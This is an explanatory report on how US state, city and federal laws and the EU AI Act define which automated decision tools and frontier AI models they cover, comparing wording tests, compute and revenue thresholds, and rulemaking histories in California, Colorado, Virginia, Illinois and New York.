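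The federal government has published inventories of its AI uses since 2021, under an executive order from President Trump's first term. Clara Langevin, also of the Federation of American Scientists, told Zou that federal agencies use more detailed criteria and a multi-stage review. Siegel Singh also prefers the federal approach to California's, but acknowledges that many federal agencies at first failed to disclose all their uses, even with guidance.

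A much wider definition takes effect in New York State on December 12, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) covers software that uses algorithms, computational models or AI to "automate, support, or replace human decision-making". It excludes spreadsheets and other basic software that does not materially affect anyone's rights, benefits or safety. The Department of Motor Vehicles could then no longer leave out facial recognition by arguing that it is not AI, because any algorithm that supports a decision can qualify.

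The law also applies to counties, towns, school districts and police districts, so it may cover the local licence plate readers that the state's inventory missed. Under the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Disclosure of automated decision-making tools by government agencies* (2026), each government body must publish its own list by December 30, with a description of every tool, its purpose and the date its use began. That section does not require anyone to check the lists. The technology office will also keep a central inventory for state agencies and can demand information from them, according to the New York State Senate's *Automated decision-making tool inventory* (2026). That provision expires in July 2028.

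## How did other states word the link between a tool and a decision?

California's employment rules cover software that "facilitates" a hiring decision, but its privacy rules cover only software that replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. Colorado and Virginia wrote tests between those two, and Illinois set no minimum degree of influence. A recruiter who used the same AI ranking the same way in every state could need to comply with only some of these laws.

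### The phrases and their definitions

The California Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's rules on employment discrimination, chose the broadest wording. Its definition covers any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or "facilitates human decision making" about one. A ranking can facilitate a decision even if the recruiter disagrees with half of it. The broad definition added fairly little to employers' burden, because state law already forbade them to discriminate by any method. PwC's *California makes waves* describes the rules, which took effect on October 1, 2025, as clarifying how that law applies to automated systems.

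Illinois's HB 3773 also builds on an existing discrimination law. According to the website AI Law Tracker, it took effect on January 1, 2026, and forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring, promotion and similar decisions. Employers must also tell workers that they use AI. The law doesn't specify how much the AI must contribute to a decision. It is narrower on technology, covering only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, so a formula whose weights a manager typed in might not qualify.

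Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision about someone's job, housing, credit or similar interests. The act defined that phrase more loosely than it sounds, since the output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. The act never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026, while a legal challenge was pending. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, less than three weeks later. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government.

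Colorado's replacement law covers output that a company uses to "make, guide or assist" a decision, but the output must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Suppose a recruiter consults a ranking but would have chosen the same people without it. The 2024 act would probably have covered the ranking because it could have altered the outcome, but the new law apparently does not, because the ranking did not affect whom the recruiter chose. Colorado cut the law's duties more than its scope. The new law drops impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, and relies mainly on notices, explanations and limited consumer rights (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

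Virginia's HB 2094 also used the phrase "substantial factor", but it required the AI's output to be the "principal basis" for the decision. The bill defined "principal basis" as using the output without human review or without a person's meaningful consideration. Although this test was narrow, Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in March 2025, partly because of the burden on small firms and start-ups, an objection businesses usually make to wide tests.

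The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote the narrowest test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, human involvement requires a reviewer who understands what the output means and how to use it, analyses it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the power to reach a different result.

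The labels are therefore a poor guide to how much each law covers. Colorado's "substantial factor" included output that merely assisted a decision. Virginia's definition of "principal basis" came close to California's replacement test, although the phrase alone might seem to include any score that outweighs the other criteria, as New York City's reading of "substantially assist" does.

### One recruiter under six tests

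Suppose 60 people apply for a job, an AI program ranks them, and a recruiter interviews the top ten. In one version, she reads only the ranking. In the other, she also reads all 60 résumés, understands how the program works and is free to change the list, but still chooses the same ten people. The table assumes that the employer is large enough for each law to apply, that the program learned from data, and that choosing whom to interview counts as an employment decision.

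| Law or rule | Status in December 2026 | She reads only the ranking | She also reads every résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| California employment rules | In force | Covered | Covered |
| Illinois HB 3773 | In force | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Repealed before it took effect | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Covered | Presumed covered under draft rules, but the employer can rebut this |
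| Virginia HB 2094 | Vetoed | Probably covered | Not covered |
| California privacy rules | Companies must comply by January 1, 2027 | Covered | Not covered |

Virginia's entry is uncertain because the bill listed access to employment among its covered decisions but excluded people acting in an employment context from its definition of a consumer.

All six tests probably cover the recruiter who reads only the ranking, so the wording matters most when a person does some work of their own. In a common middle case, the recruiter reads only the 20 highest-ranked résumés, and California's privacy definition leaves open whether that counts as human involvement in rejecting the other 40 applicants.

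### How California's privacy definition shrank

California's voters created the privacy agency in 2020 through Proposition 24, which directed it to write rules on access and opt-out rights for automated decision-making technology (ADMT). According to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the agency's November 2024 draft covered technology that would "execute" a decision, replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. A score could substantially facilitate a decision by serving as a key factor in a person's judgement, so the draft would have covered the recruiter who read every résumé if the ranking weighed heavily in her decision.

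In May 2025 the agency replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace" and added the test of human involvement. It also deleted "execute", but only because "replace" already covered the same cases. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lists other cuts to what the ADMT rules covered:

- They no longer apply separately to extensive profiling of workers, students or people in public places, to behavioural advertising, or to training the technology on personal information.
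- Insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services are no longer among the "significant decisions" that trigger duties. Finance, housing, education, employment and health care remain.

The agency said it adopted the new definition mainly to focus on a higher-risk use, make the rules simpler for businesses, and bring them closer to those of other jurisdictions. It also said that it was responding to comments that recommended a narrower definition, and that it might revisit the wording later.

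Business groups had pressed for that change for some time. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025), the agency said that businesses and their representatives wrote 90 percent of the comments it received before its 2024 listening sessions. CalChamber's *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), a submission by the California Chamber of Commerce, made the most detailed legal case. It argued that the agency had no authority to regulate technology that only supports a decision, because such technology does not make the decision. It asked the agency to limit opt-outs to significant decisions made "without human involvement", the phrase that later appeared in the rule.

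The day after that submission, 18 state legislators sent the agency a critical letter on official letterhead. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule* (2025) reported that the lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, later confirmed that the Chamber had drafted it. In April Governor Gavin Newsom also wrote to the board, warning of "substantial costs" and urging it to stay within its mandate. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side* reports both his letter and board member Alastair Mactaggart's fear that companies would overwhelm the agency's small staff with lawsuits.

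A coalition of nearly 30 unions, privacy groups and digital rights groups asked the agency not to narrow the text, but the board voted unanimously for the narrower version on May 1. Two leaders whom observers considered friendly to consumers had recently left the agency, including Vinhcent Le, the board member who had led the drafting.

This is much better evidence of business influence than the record of New York City's hiring law. The agency acknowledged that comments had prompted the new definition, and it adopted language that the Chamber had requested. But the Chamber had argued that a decision is not automated if a person is able to overturn it, and under the final rule that person must also understand the output and analyse the relevant information. In July, CalChamber (2025) still complained that Newsom's suggestions seemed to have "fallen on deaf ears", which is hard to reconcile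 with the agency's changes.

### What the agency's estimates measured

The agency's consultants had estimated the cost of the broader draft before the formal rulemaking began, in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024). They calculated that 52,326 businesses fell under California's privacy law, but they had no data on how many of these used ADMT in the ways the draft covered, so they worked out results for three assumed shares. The agency later based its own estimate for the narrower rule on its "knowledge and expertise".

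| Estimate | Assumed share of businesses | Businesses covered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024, low | 25% | 13,082 |
| August 2024, medium | 50% | 26,163 |
| August 2024, high | 100% | 52,326 |
| 2025, after the definition changed | 10% | 5,233 |

Agency staff predicted that the change would release 90 percent of the businesses originally covered. That percentage is based on the high estimate of original coverage, which assumed that every business under the privacy law used covered ADMT. Using the low estimate, the reduction is 60 percent. Both percentages are uncertain because the agency never counted the businesses that used this technology.

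The cost estimates depend on the same assumptions. Behnke and colleagues assumed that each business would need 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time in the first year. At $91.14 an hour, that comes to between $21,874 and $32,810. They averaged the three scenarios to reach a total of $835 million. Staff later put the first-year cost at $143 million, or about $27,300 for each of the 5,233 businesses. This is almost exactly the midpoint of the earlier range, so the lower total seems to come entirely from covering fewer businesses.

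The agency also reported that the ten-year cost of its whole package had fallen from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, but the package also includes rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. The 2024 assessment implies a ten-year cost of roughly $2 billion to $3 billion for the ADMT rules, compared with $448 million in the final version, so narrowing those rules accounts for roughly a third to a half of the saving.

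The estimates cannot show whether narrowing the definition was worthwhile, because the agency quantified only the benefits of preventing cybercrime and put no monetary value on the benefits of the ADMT rules. The calculation therefore includes a landlord's cost of giving notice but not the loss to someone wrongly refused a flat by a tool.

### Small firms and ordinary software

California's privacy rules apply only to companies that have annual revenue of about $28 million or more, that buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's new law has no size threshold and covers nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Its 2024 predecessor would have excused some employers with fewer than 50 staff from several duties, such as impact assessments. California's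 employment rules apply to employers with at least five employees, and the Illinois law to those with at least one.

The usual argument for size limits is that compliance has a large fixed cost. A first-year cost of $27,300 would be 2.7 percent of revenue for a company with $1 million in sales but 0.1 percent for one with $28 million. But revenue is a weak proxy for harm. An applicant rejected because of a faulty score loses the same job whether the employer is large or small, and small employers may be less able to test the software they buy. Lighter duties for small firms would reduce their costs while keeping some protection for their applicants.

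Exemptions for ordinary software are narrower than they appear. California's privacy rules exclude calculators, databases and spreadsheets only if they "do not replace human decisionmaking". CalChamber called the draft text circular because, under a similar condition, a calculator was not automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) unless a business used it as ADMT. That is a fair description, but the condition stops a company from claiming the exemption for an automated scoring system it runs in a spreadsheet. According to the National Law Review, an earlier draft gave the example of a spreadsheet analysis that decides who gets promoted. The final text omits the example, but a business that let the spreadsheet decide would still be covered.

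Colorado's new law excludes antivirus software, calculators, databases and certain natural language tools (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the state to also exclude any tool that applies fixed criteria set by people, such as an "if-then" eligibility check. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on the Chamber's behalf that such tools exercise no discretion of their own. Exempting a program that checks whether a nurse has a licence would be reasonable, but a general exemption would be risky because a fixed formula can be badly wrong, as Idaho's disability benefits formula was.

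### Trivial tools and nominal reviewers

Businesses object to broad wording mainly because so much software helps somebody decide something. CalChamber's best example is a program that checks whether a benefits application is missing documents, so that a case manager can ask for them. The program facilitates a decision, but giving every applicant a notice and a right to opt out would achieve little. CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025) made the same complaint about a California bill on automated decisions, arguing that it would reach low-risk software in companies of every size.

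Supporters of wider rules reply that a company can escape a narrow test by adding a person to the process and calling the tool advisory. California's rule partly prevents this, because a manager who approves every recommendation without reading anything else does not count as involved. The rule is harder to apply when a manager opens each applicant's file for 20 seconds and has formal authority to change the result but almost never does. The company can document a review for every applicant, and the agency would have to show that 20 seconds of reading was not analysis. Meanwhile, the company has decided for itself that it owes applicants no notice, so they may not know they have anything to complain about.

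Colorado's Department of Law has tried to address this problem with a presumption. When it consulted on draft rules in August 2026, it offered a low and a high threshold for when a factor is more than trivial. In October it chose the version that the U.S. Chamber preferred, presumably the higher one. But under the October draft, a tool is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the outcome was consistent with it. A company can rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information.

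Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer and an accurate tool will often agree. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose each makes the right yes-or-no decision 90 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 81 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong in 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree in 82 percent of cases even if the tool never influences the reviewer. Agreement in a single case is therefore weak evidence that the tool affected the decision.

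The presumption is easier to defend as a way of allocating the burden of proof. The company knows what its reviewers read and how often they overruled the tool, while the applicant and the regulator usually do not. A company whose reviewers work independently should be able to produce records that show this. The drawback is that careful companies must keep those records for many decisions that the tool did not influence. Crenshaw also fears that companies will see less point in human review if it does not take them out of the law's scope.

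The draft's other ground for rebuttal, a "consistently applied" hard cut-off, needs limits. It makes sense where an employer rejects everyone without a required licence. But if it also covered a cut-off on the AI's own ranking, an employer could argue that because it always interviews the top ten, the ranking had no material influence, even though the ranking determined who was interviewed.

Colorado's statute also offers a way to exclude trivial tools without making coverage depend on whether a person is involved. Zweifel-Keegan notes that incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count as material influence. That would probably exclude the program that looks for missing documents but cover an AI ranking that changes who gets an interview. Officials would still have to judge borderline cases, but by the tool's effect on applicants rather than by how attentively somebody read a file.

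### No compliance results yet

No compliance evidence yet shows that wider wording works better. Virginia's bill and Colorado's first act never took effect, and companies do not have to comply with Colorado's second act or California's ADMT rules until January 1, 2027. The Illinois law and California's employment rules are in force, but neither requires employers to publish a bias audit, so researchers cannot repeat the searches they made in New York City. California's inventory of government systems was empty in its first year despite the broad word "assist", which suggests that wide wording achieves little if nobody checks the answers.

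Because the rules in California and Colorado start on the same date, researchers could check whether large employers that use the same hiring software in both states notify applicants in Colorado but not in California. Such a difference would show that the wording had changed what applicants learn, but not whether the notices led employers to make fairer decisions.

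## How do frontier AI laws decide which models and companies are covered?

Nearly all frontier AI laws count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the newest ones then use revenue to decide which companies face the heaviest duties. The American laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union sets it at 10^25. California and New York kept the same number through two years of drafting, and the disputes there were mostly about financial thresholds, models built on another company's model, and what covered developers would have to do. Critics of the New York City Council's 2026 bills think those bills define AI so broadly that they could cover a shop that uses AI to schedule its staff.

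| Law | Compute test | Cost or revenue test | Modified models | Who carries the duties | Start and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26, or over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | No separate rule | Companies developing such models or intending to | October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 creates a presumption of systemic risk | None | A company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute | Providers | August 2, 2025; in force |
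| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 | Compute cost over $100 million | Covers fine-tuning of a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million | Developers | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the fuller duties | Later training counts towards the total | Frontier developers | January 1, 2026; in force |
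| New York RAISE Act, as passed and signed in 2025 | Over 10^26 | Compute cost over $100 million | Covers some distilled models | Large developers | 90 days after becoming law; replaced in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the fuller duties | Later training counts towards the total | Frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |

### The executive order's interim number

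President Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought the training compute threshold of 10^26 operations into American law as a stopgap. The order's main definition, of a "dual-use foundation model", covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company could not apply that definition without testing its model, so the order required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and supplied numerical thresholds to use in the meantime.

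A company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report its training, security and safety test results to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently accepted that a specialised model could be dangerous with much less training compute.

The order also required anyone with a computing cluster theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second for AI training to report it. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days, though real training is well below the theoretical maximum speed. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finalised them when President Trump revoked the order.

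### Europe's rebuttable presumption

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. By 2023 the European Parliament wanted binding duties for all foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct would be enough. In December 2023 negotiators settled on modest duties for providers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk".

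The Act defines systemic risk by a model's "high-impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The legal category therefore depends on capability, and the compute threshold determines who bears the burden of proof, much as Colorado's draft presumption does for hiring tools.

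The modest duties also needed a test for which models they cover, because the Act describes a general-purpose model only as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model qualifies if it was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A consultation draft that spring had set the threshold at 10^22. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even above 10^23, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

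The American threshold is ten times the European one, so some models are covered only in Europe. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Its provider must notify the European Commission, but the model is not a frontier model under California or New York law. The European count also includes more activities, such as generating synthetic training data, which the American statutes do not mention.

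### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's first draft of SB 1047, in February 2024, was meant to keep pace with the technology. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that could reasonably be expected to match them on standard benchmarks. Start-ups and investors feared that the performance clause would eventually reach them, since cheaper models tend to catch up with older expensive ones. By the summer, Wiener had replaced that clause with a cost threshold, so that a covered model had to use both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute at average cloud prices. He could then tell start-ups and universities that the bill did not apply to them.

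Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, also wanted to know when responsibility for a modified copy passed to whoever modified it. The bill made the original developer responsible for some dangers arising from modified copies. Under the August amendments, fine-tuning, or further training, created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This protected small companies that adapted someone else's model. It did much less for Meta, which released the weights of its largest models and opposed the bill, because the original developer stayed responsible if the fine-tuning fell short of either threshold.

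Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it would apply strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.

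The objection about small models is that the law would cover too few models, which is a weak reason for leaving the large ones uncovered. A legislature can add a lower threshold for dangerous specialised models, as the executive order did for biology. The worry about false security would be more convincing with evidence that people become less careful when a law covers only part of a risk, but the message included none.

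The objection about settings is stronger for some harms than for others. Using a large model to answer questions about parcel deliveries creates little danger, and a duty tied to that use would be excessive. But SB 1047 targeted harms such as mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure. A model capable of helping with those can help any user who gets past its safeguards, whatever its developer built it for. To limit that danger, a law has to cover the model before anyone knows where people will use it.

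### The same number with lighter duties

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Coverage does not depend on where a developer deploys its model, and there is no lower threshold for specialised models, so both objections in the veto message also apply to SB 53.

The duties changed far more than the coverage between SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to hire outside auditors, and to withhold a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish information, report serious incidents, and follow their own published safety plans. The dispute over scope in New York City's task force also depended partly on duties.

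After the veto, Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice. In a June 2025 report, they judged training compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's cost, but advised combining it with other measures for most purposes. Wiener then expanded SB 53, originally mostly a whistleblower protection bill, into a transparency law. Amendments that September split developers into two tiers. Every "frontier developer" has basic duties, and more extensive duties apply to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

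### New York changes from cost to revenue

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with coverage tests based on spending. According to *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Hunton, the act applied to "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million.

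The act also counted some "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. This clause mattered mainly for the small models that the biggest developers make from their own large ones, because the spending test made it unlikely that a start-up would be covered. A company that spent $6 million on distilling another company's frontier model, and nothing else on frontier models, would have been far below the $100 million total.

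Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its whole text with that of California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed it on December 19, 2025, after its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed to a compromise that the legislature would enact later. In her signing memorandum, she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

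That complaint fits the duties better than the scope clause, which consisted largely of numbers. The June text prohibited a developer from releasing a model that it had determined would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and companies could disagree for a long time about what was unreasonable. The compromise removed that prohibition, dropped distilled models and the cost test, and adopted California's two tiers. The amending bill reached the legislature on January 6, 2026 and passed its second chamber on March 11, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul signed it on March 27.

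MultiState concludes that both versions cover the most advanced developers. That is probably true of today's largest companies, but the change of test can matter a great deal for others. Consider two invented ones:

| | Well-funded start-up | Established company |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Cost of that compute | $300 million | $60 million |
| Revenue last year | $40 million | $600 million |
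| RAISE as passed in June 2025 | All duties | Not covered |
| RAISE as amended | Basic duties | All duties |

The amendment therefore narrowed the law for one kind of developer and widened it for another. Companies already calculate their revenue, but it is as weak a proxy for danger here as in California's privacy rules, because a lab can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it sells anything. Spending on compute tracks a model's capabilities more closely, but the same training run gets cheaper as chips improve, so a fixed dollar threshold gradually stops covering models that a fixed threshold of computing operations would still cover.

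The revenue test also works with a delay, so a developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not be a large frontier developer until January 2028. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a rich parent company cannot avoid coverage by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. But an investor that does not control the laboratory is not an affiliate, so its revenue does not count.

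### What the lower tier leaves out

Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the start-up in the table has fairly few duties. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a large frontier developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments, and report regularly on dangers from using its models internally.

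Enforcement differs even more by developer size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law without facing those penalties. The June version set maximum fines ten times higher.

The amended act sets several other limits on its scope:

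- It applies only to frontier models that somebody develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State. MultiState suggests that this could help the act survive a challenge under the constitutional doctrine that limits state interference with interstate commerce.
- It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research, as well as Empire AI, a publicly supported research consortium.
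- "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. The June version had used 100 people.
- Information that a model gives out does not count if it is publicly accessible in similar form elsewhere, other than from another foundation model.

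Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Local Law 144 has nothing like this. The list will not show why a particular company is absent, but there are few candidates, and outsiders can often find out or estimate a company's revenue. Compute is harder for them to check. This part of the act is also drafted a little carelessly, because it sets a daily fine of $1,000 for anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a filing but does not define that term, only "large frontier developer."

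### Who answers for a modified model?

DWT advises that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, host, license or build applications on other people's models. Companies that retrain those models are harder to classify. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and releases its weights. A second company then spends $20 million fine-tuning it with another 4 × 10^25 operations.

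Under SB 1047, the second company would have created a new covered model, because its fine-tuning exceeded both thresholds. Under the Commission's guidelines, it does not become a provider, because it used less than 5 × 10^25, a third of the original compute.

The wording that New York took from California is unclear on this point. The compute total includes "the original training run" and later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The two stages add up to 1.9 × 10^26 operations, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the second company used less than half of it. The company could fairly argue that it is not a frontier developer. A regulator could reply that the law requires the company to count the original run too.

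The counting rule works better for a laboratory that keeps training its own model. If the laboratory uses 8 × 10^25 operations on initial training and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and it cannot avoid the law by counting the stages separately. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under RAISE and could settle how the law treats the second company. DWT notes that California's law gives its agency no comparable power.

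### The City Council's bills

On September 25, 2026, City Council Speaker Julie Menin announced ten bills that would regulate AI products in New York City directly: Introductions 2599 to 2606 and two earlier ones, 161 and 504. Menin, a former DCWP commissioner, told Gioino that the city regulates everything from barber shops to nail salons while AI has "very little regulation" (*New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, 2026).

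Introduction 2602, the lead bill, would require a third party to validate an "AI model" before anyone could advertise, sell or deploy it in the city. AlleyWatch, a start-up news site that opposes the bill, gives the fullest description in *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026). Validators would check data quality, bias, decision outputs, privacy and security, and anything else the city's Cyber Command required. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that every system would also need a "kill switch" that a person must operate.

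The business and the validator each face a penalty of $25,000 per instance, and Menin has said that it would apply to each agent in a swarm. A firm running 40 unvalidated agents could therefore owe $1 million, the most that the largest developers could owe for a first violation of RAISE.

AlleyWatch objects most strongly to the word "deploy". It asks whether a Brooklyn accounting firm with an AI assistant, or a clinic that uses AI to transcribe appointments, would be deploying the underlying model. Such businesses cannot inspect or certify that model. RAISE avoids the problem by defining "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so a clinic that only uses one does not deploy it. The Council could adopt that definition by adding one sentence.

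In written testimony for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Tomkowitz (2026) argued more broadly that terms such as "AI model", "AI provider", "chatbot" and "AI advertisement" could cover routine software, customer service tools and other common business systems. Tomkowitz wanted Introduction 2602 to cover only clearly defined high-risk applications and to require assessment and documentation instead of approval before use. He also opposed making companies comply with standards that the city had not yet written.

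The Chamber has asked for narrower definitions in nearly every dispute over these laws, but its objection has force here. A city that used wording similar to RAISE's definition of an AI model, without RAISE's other limits, would be asking validators to examine an enormous number of products. That definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, which could include staff-scheduling software. The breadth does no harm in RAISE because two further definitions narrow it, one requiring a general-purpose foundation model and the other 10^26 operations.

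Tomkowitz is less persuasive in suggesting that RAISE may make the city's bills unnecessary. RAISE would not require anyone to check a clinic's transcription tool for errors or bias. It does not require outside validation even of frontier models, because legislators removed its third-party audit duty before passing it. A May 2026 New York State Senate bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would add third-party verification to RAISE, and an Assembly version followed in July. The Senate bill builds on RAISE's existing definitions, so it would avoid most of the city bill's overbreadth.

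The other city bills use many of the same terms for different purposes. Introduction 2600 would let people sue AI companies for foreseeable harm when someone exploits a failure to maintain reasonable safeguards. Introduction 2603 would require disclosures and bar misleading claims about safety, and Introduction 2605 would give whistleblowers a share of fines. A broad definition is easier to defend for a ban on false claims than for a requirement to get approval before sale, because an honest company can obey the ban with little effort.

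### The October 5 hearing

All 51 Council members were due to take part in the hearing, which lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). Former employees of AI companies spoke first. Chen's list of scheduled witnesses includes Jacob Coxon (formerly at Anthropic), Alex Turner (formerly at Google DeepMind) and Daniel Kokotajlo (formerly at OpenAI). Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta answered questions under oath.

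EPIC (2026) reported that none of the four companies' representatives could quantify the likelihood of catastrophic risk. When Menin asked, none could confirm that their company had liability insurance for it. These answers support closer scrutiny of frontier developers, but they have little bearing on whether a retailer's scheduling software needs a validator.

EPIC's counsel, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, urged the Council to address the harms that AI is already causing New Yorkers. Doing so requires a law that covers more than frontier models, because a faulty benefits formula or hiring score can do serious damage even if it took almost no compute to train. The Council was considering both these everyday harms and catastrophic risks at one hearing, and a definition suited to one will fit the other badly. Separate bills could define coverage by training compute for catastrophic risks and by the effect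 on a person's job, housing or benefits for everyday harms.

The bills were still before the Council when the Chamber published its testimony in late October.

### Federal proposals

Congress has not enacted a scope clause for frontier models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would use the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers must submit their systems to a federal testing programme. Senator Ted Cruz had proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. By September 2026 he was backing a bipartisan safety bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, Gioino reports.

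The Trump administration has focused on limiting state laws. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge those that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT considers SB 53 and RAISE prime targets. The administration's later policy framework asks Congress to override state AI laws, including those that regulate "AI development". That phrase would need a definition. It clearly describes a law about training frontier models, but it fits Local Law 144 much less well because that law regulates how employers use tools that others have already developed.

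## Can a compute threshold be avoided or go out of date?

A compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. By December 2026 this was already happening to the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some of the most capable, fell below it. A developer can also avoid a threshold on purpose, for example by training a large model and using it to teach a smaller one. There is little public evidence that anyone has done so for legal reasons.

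### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token comes from the two steps of training. To predict one token, a word or piece of a word, a language model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations each. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open model released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens:

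6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

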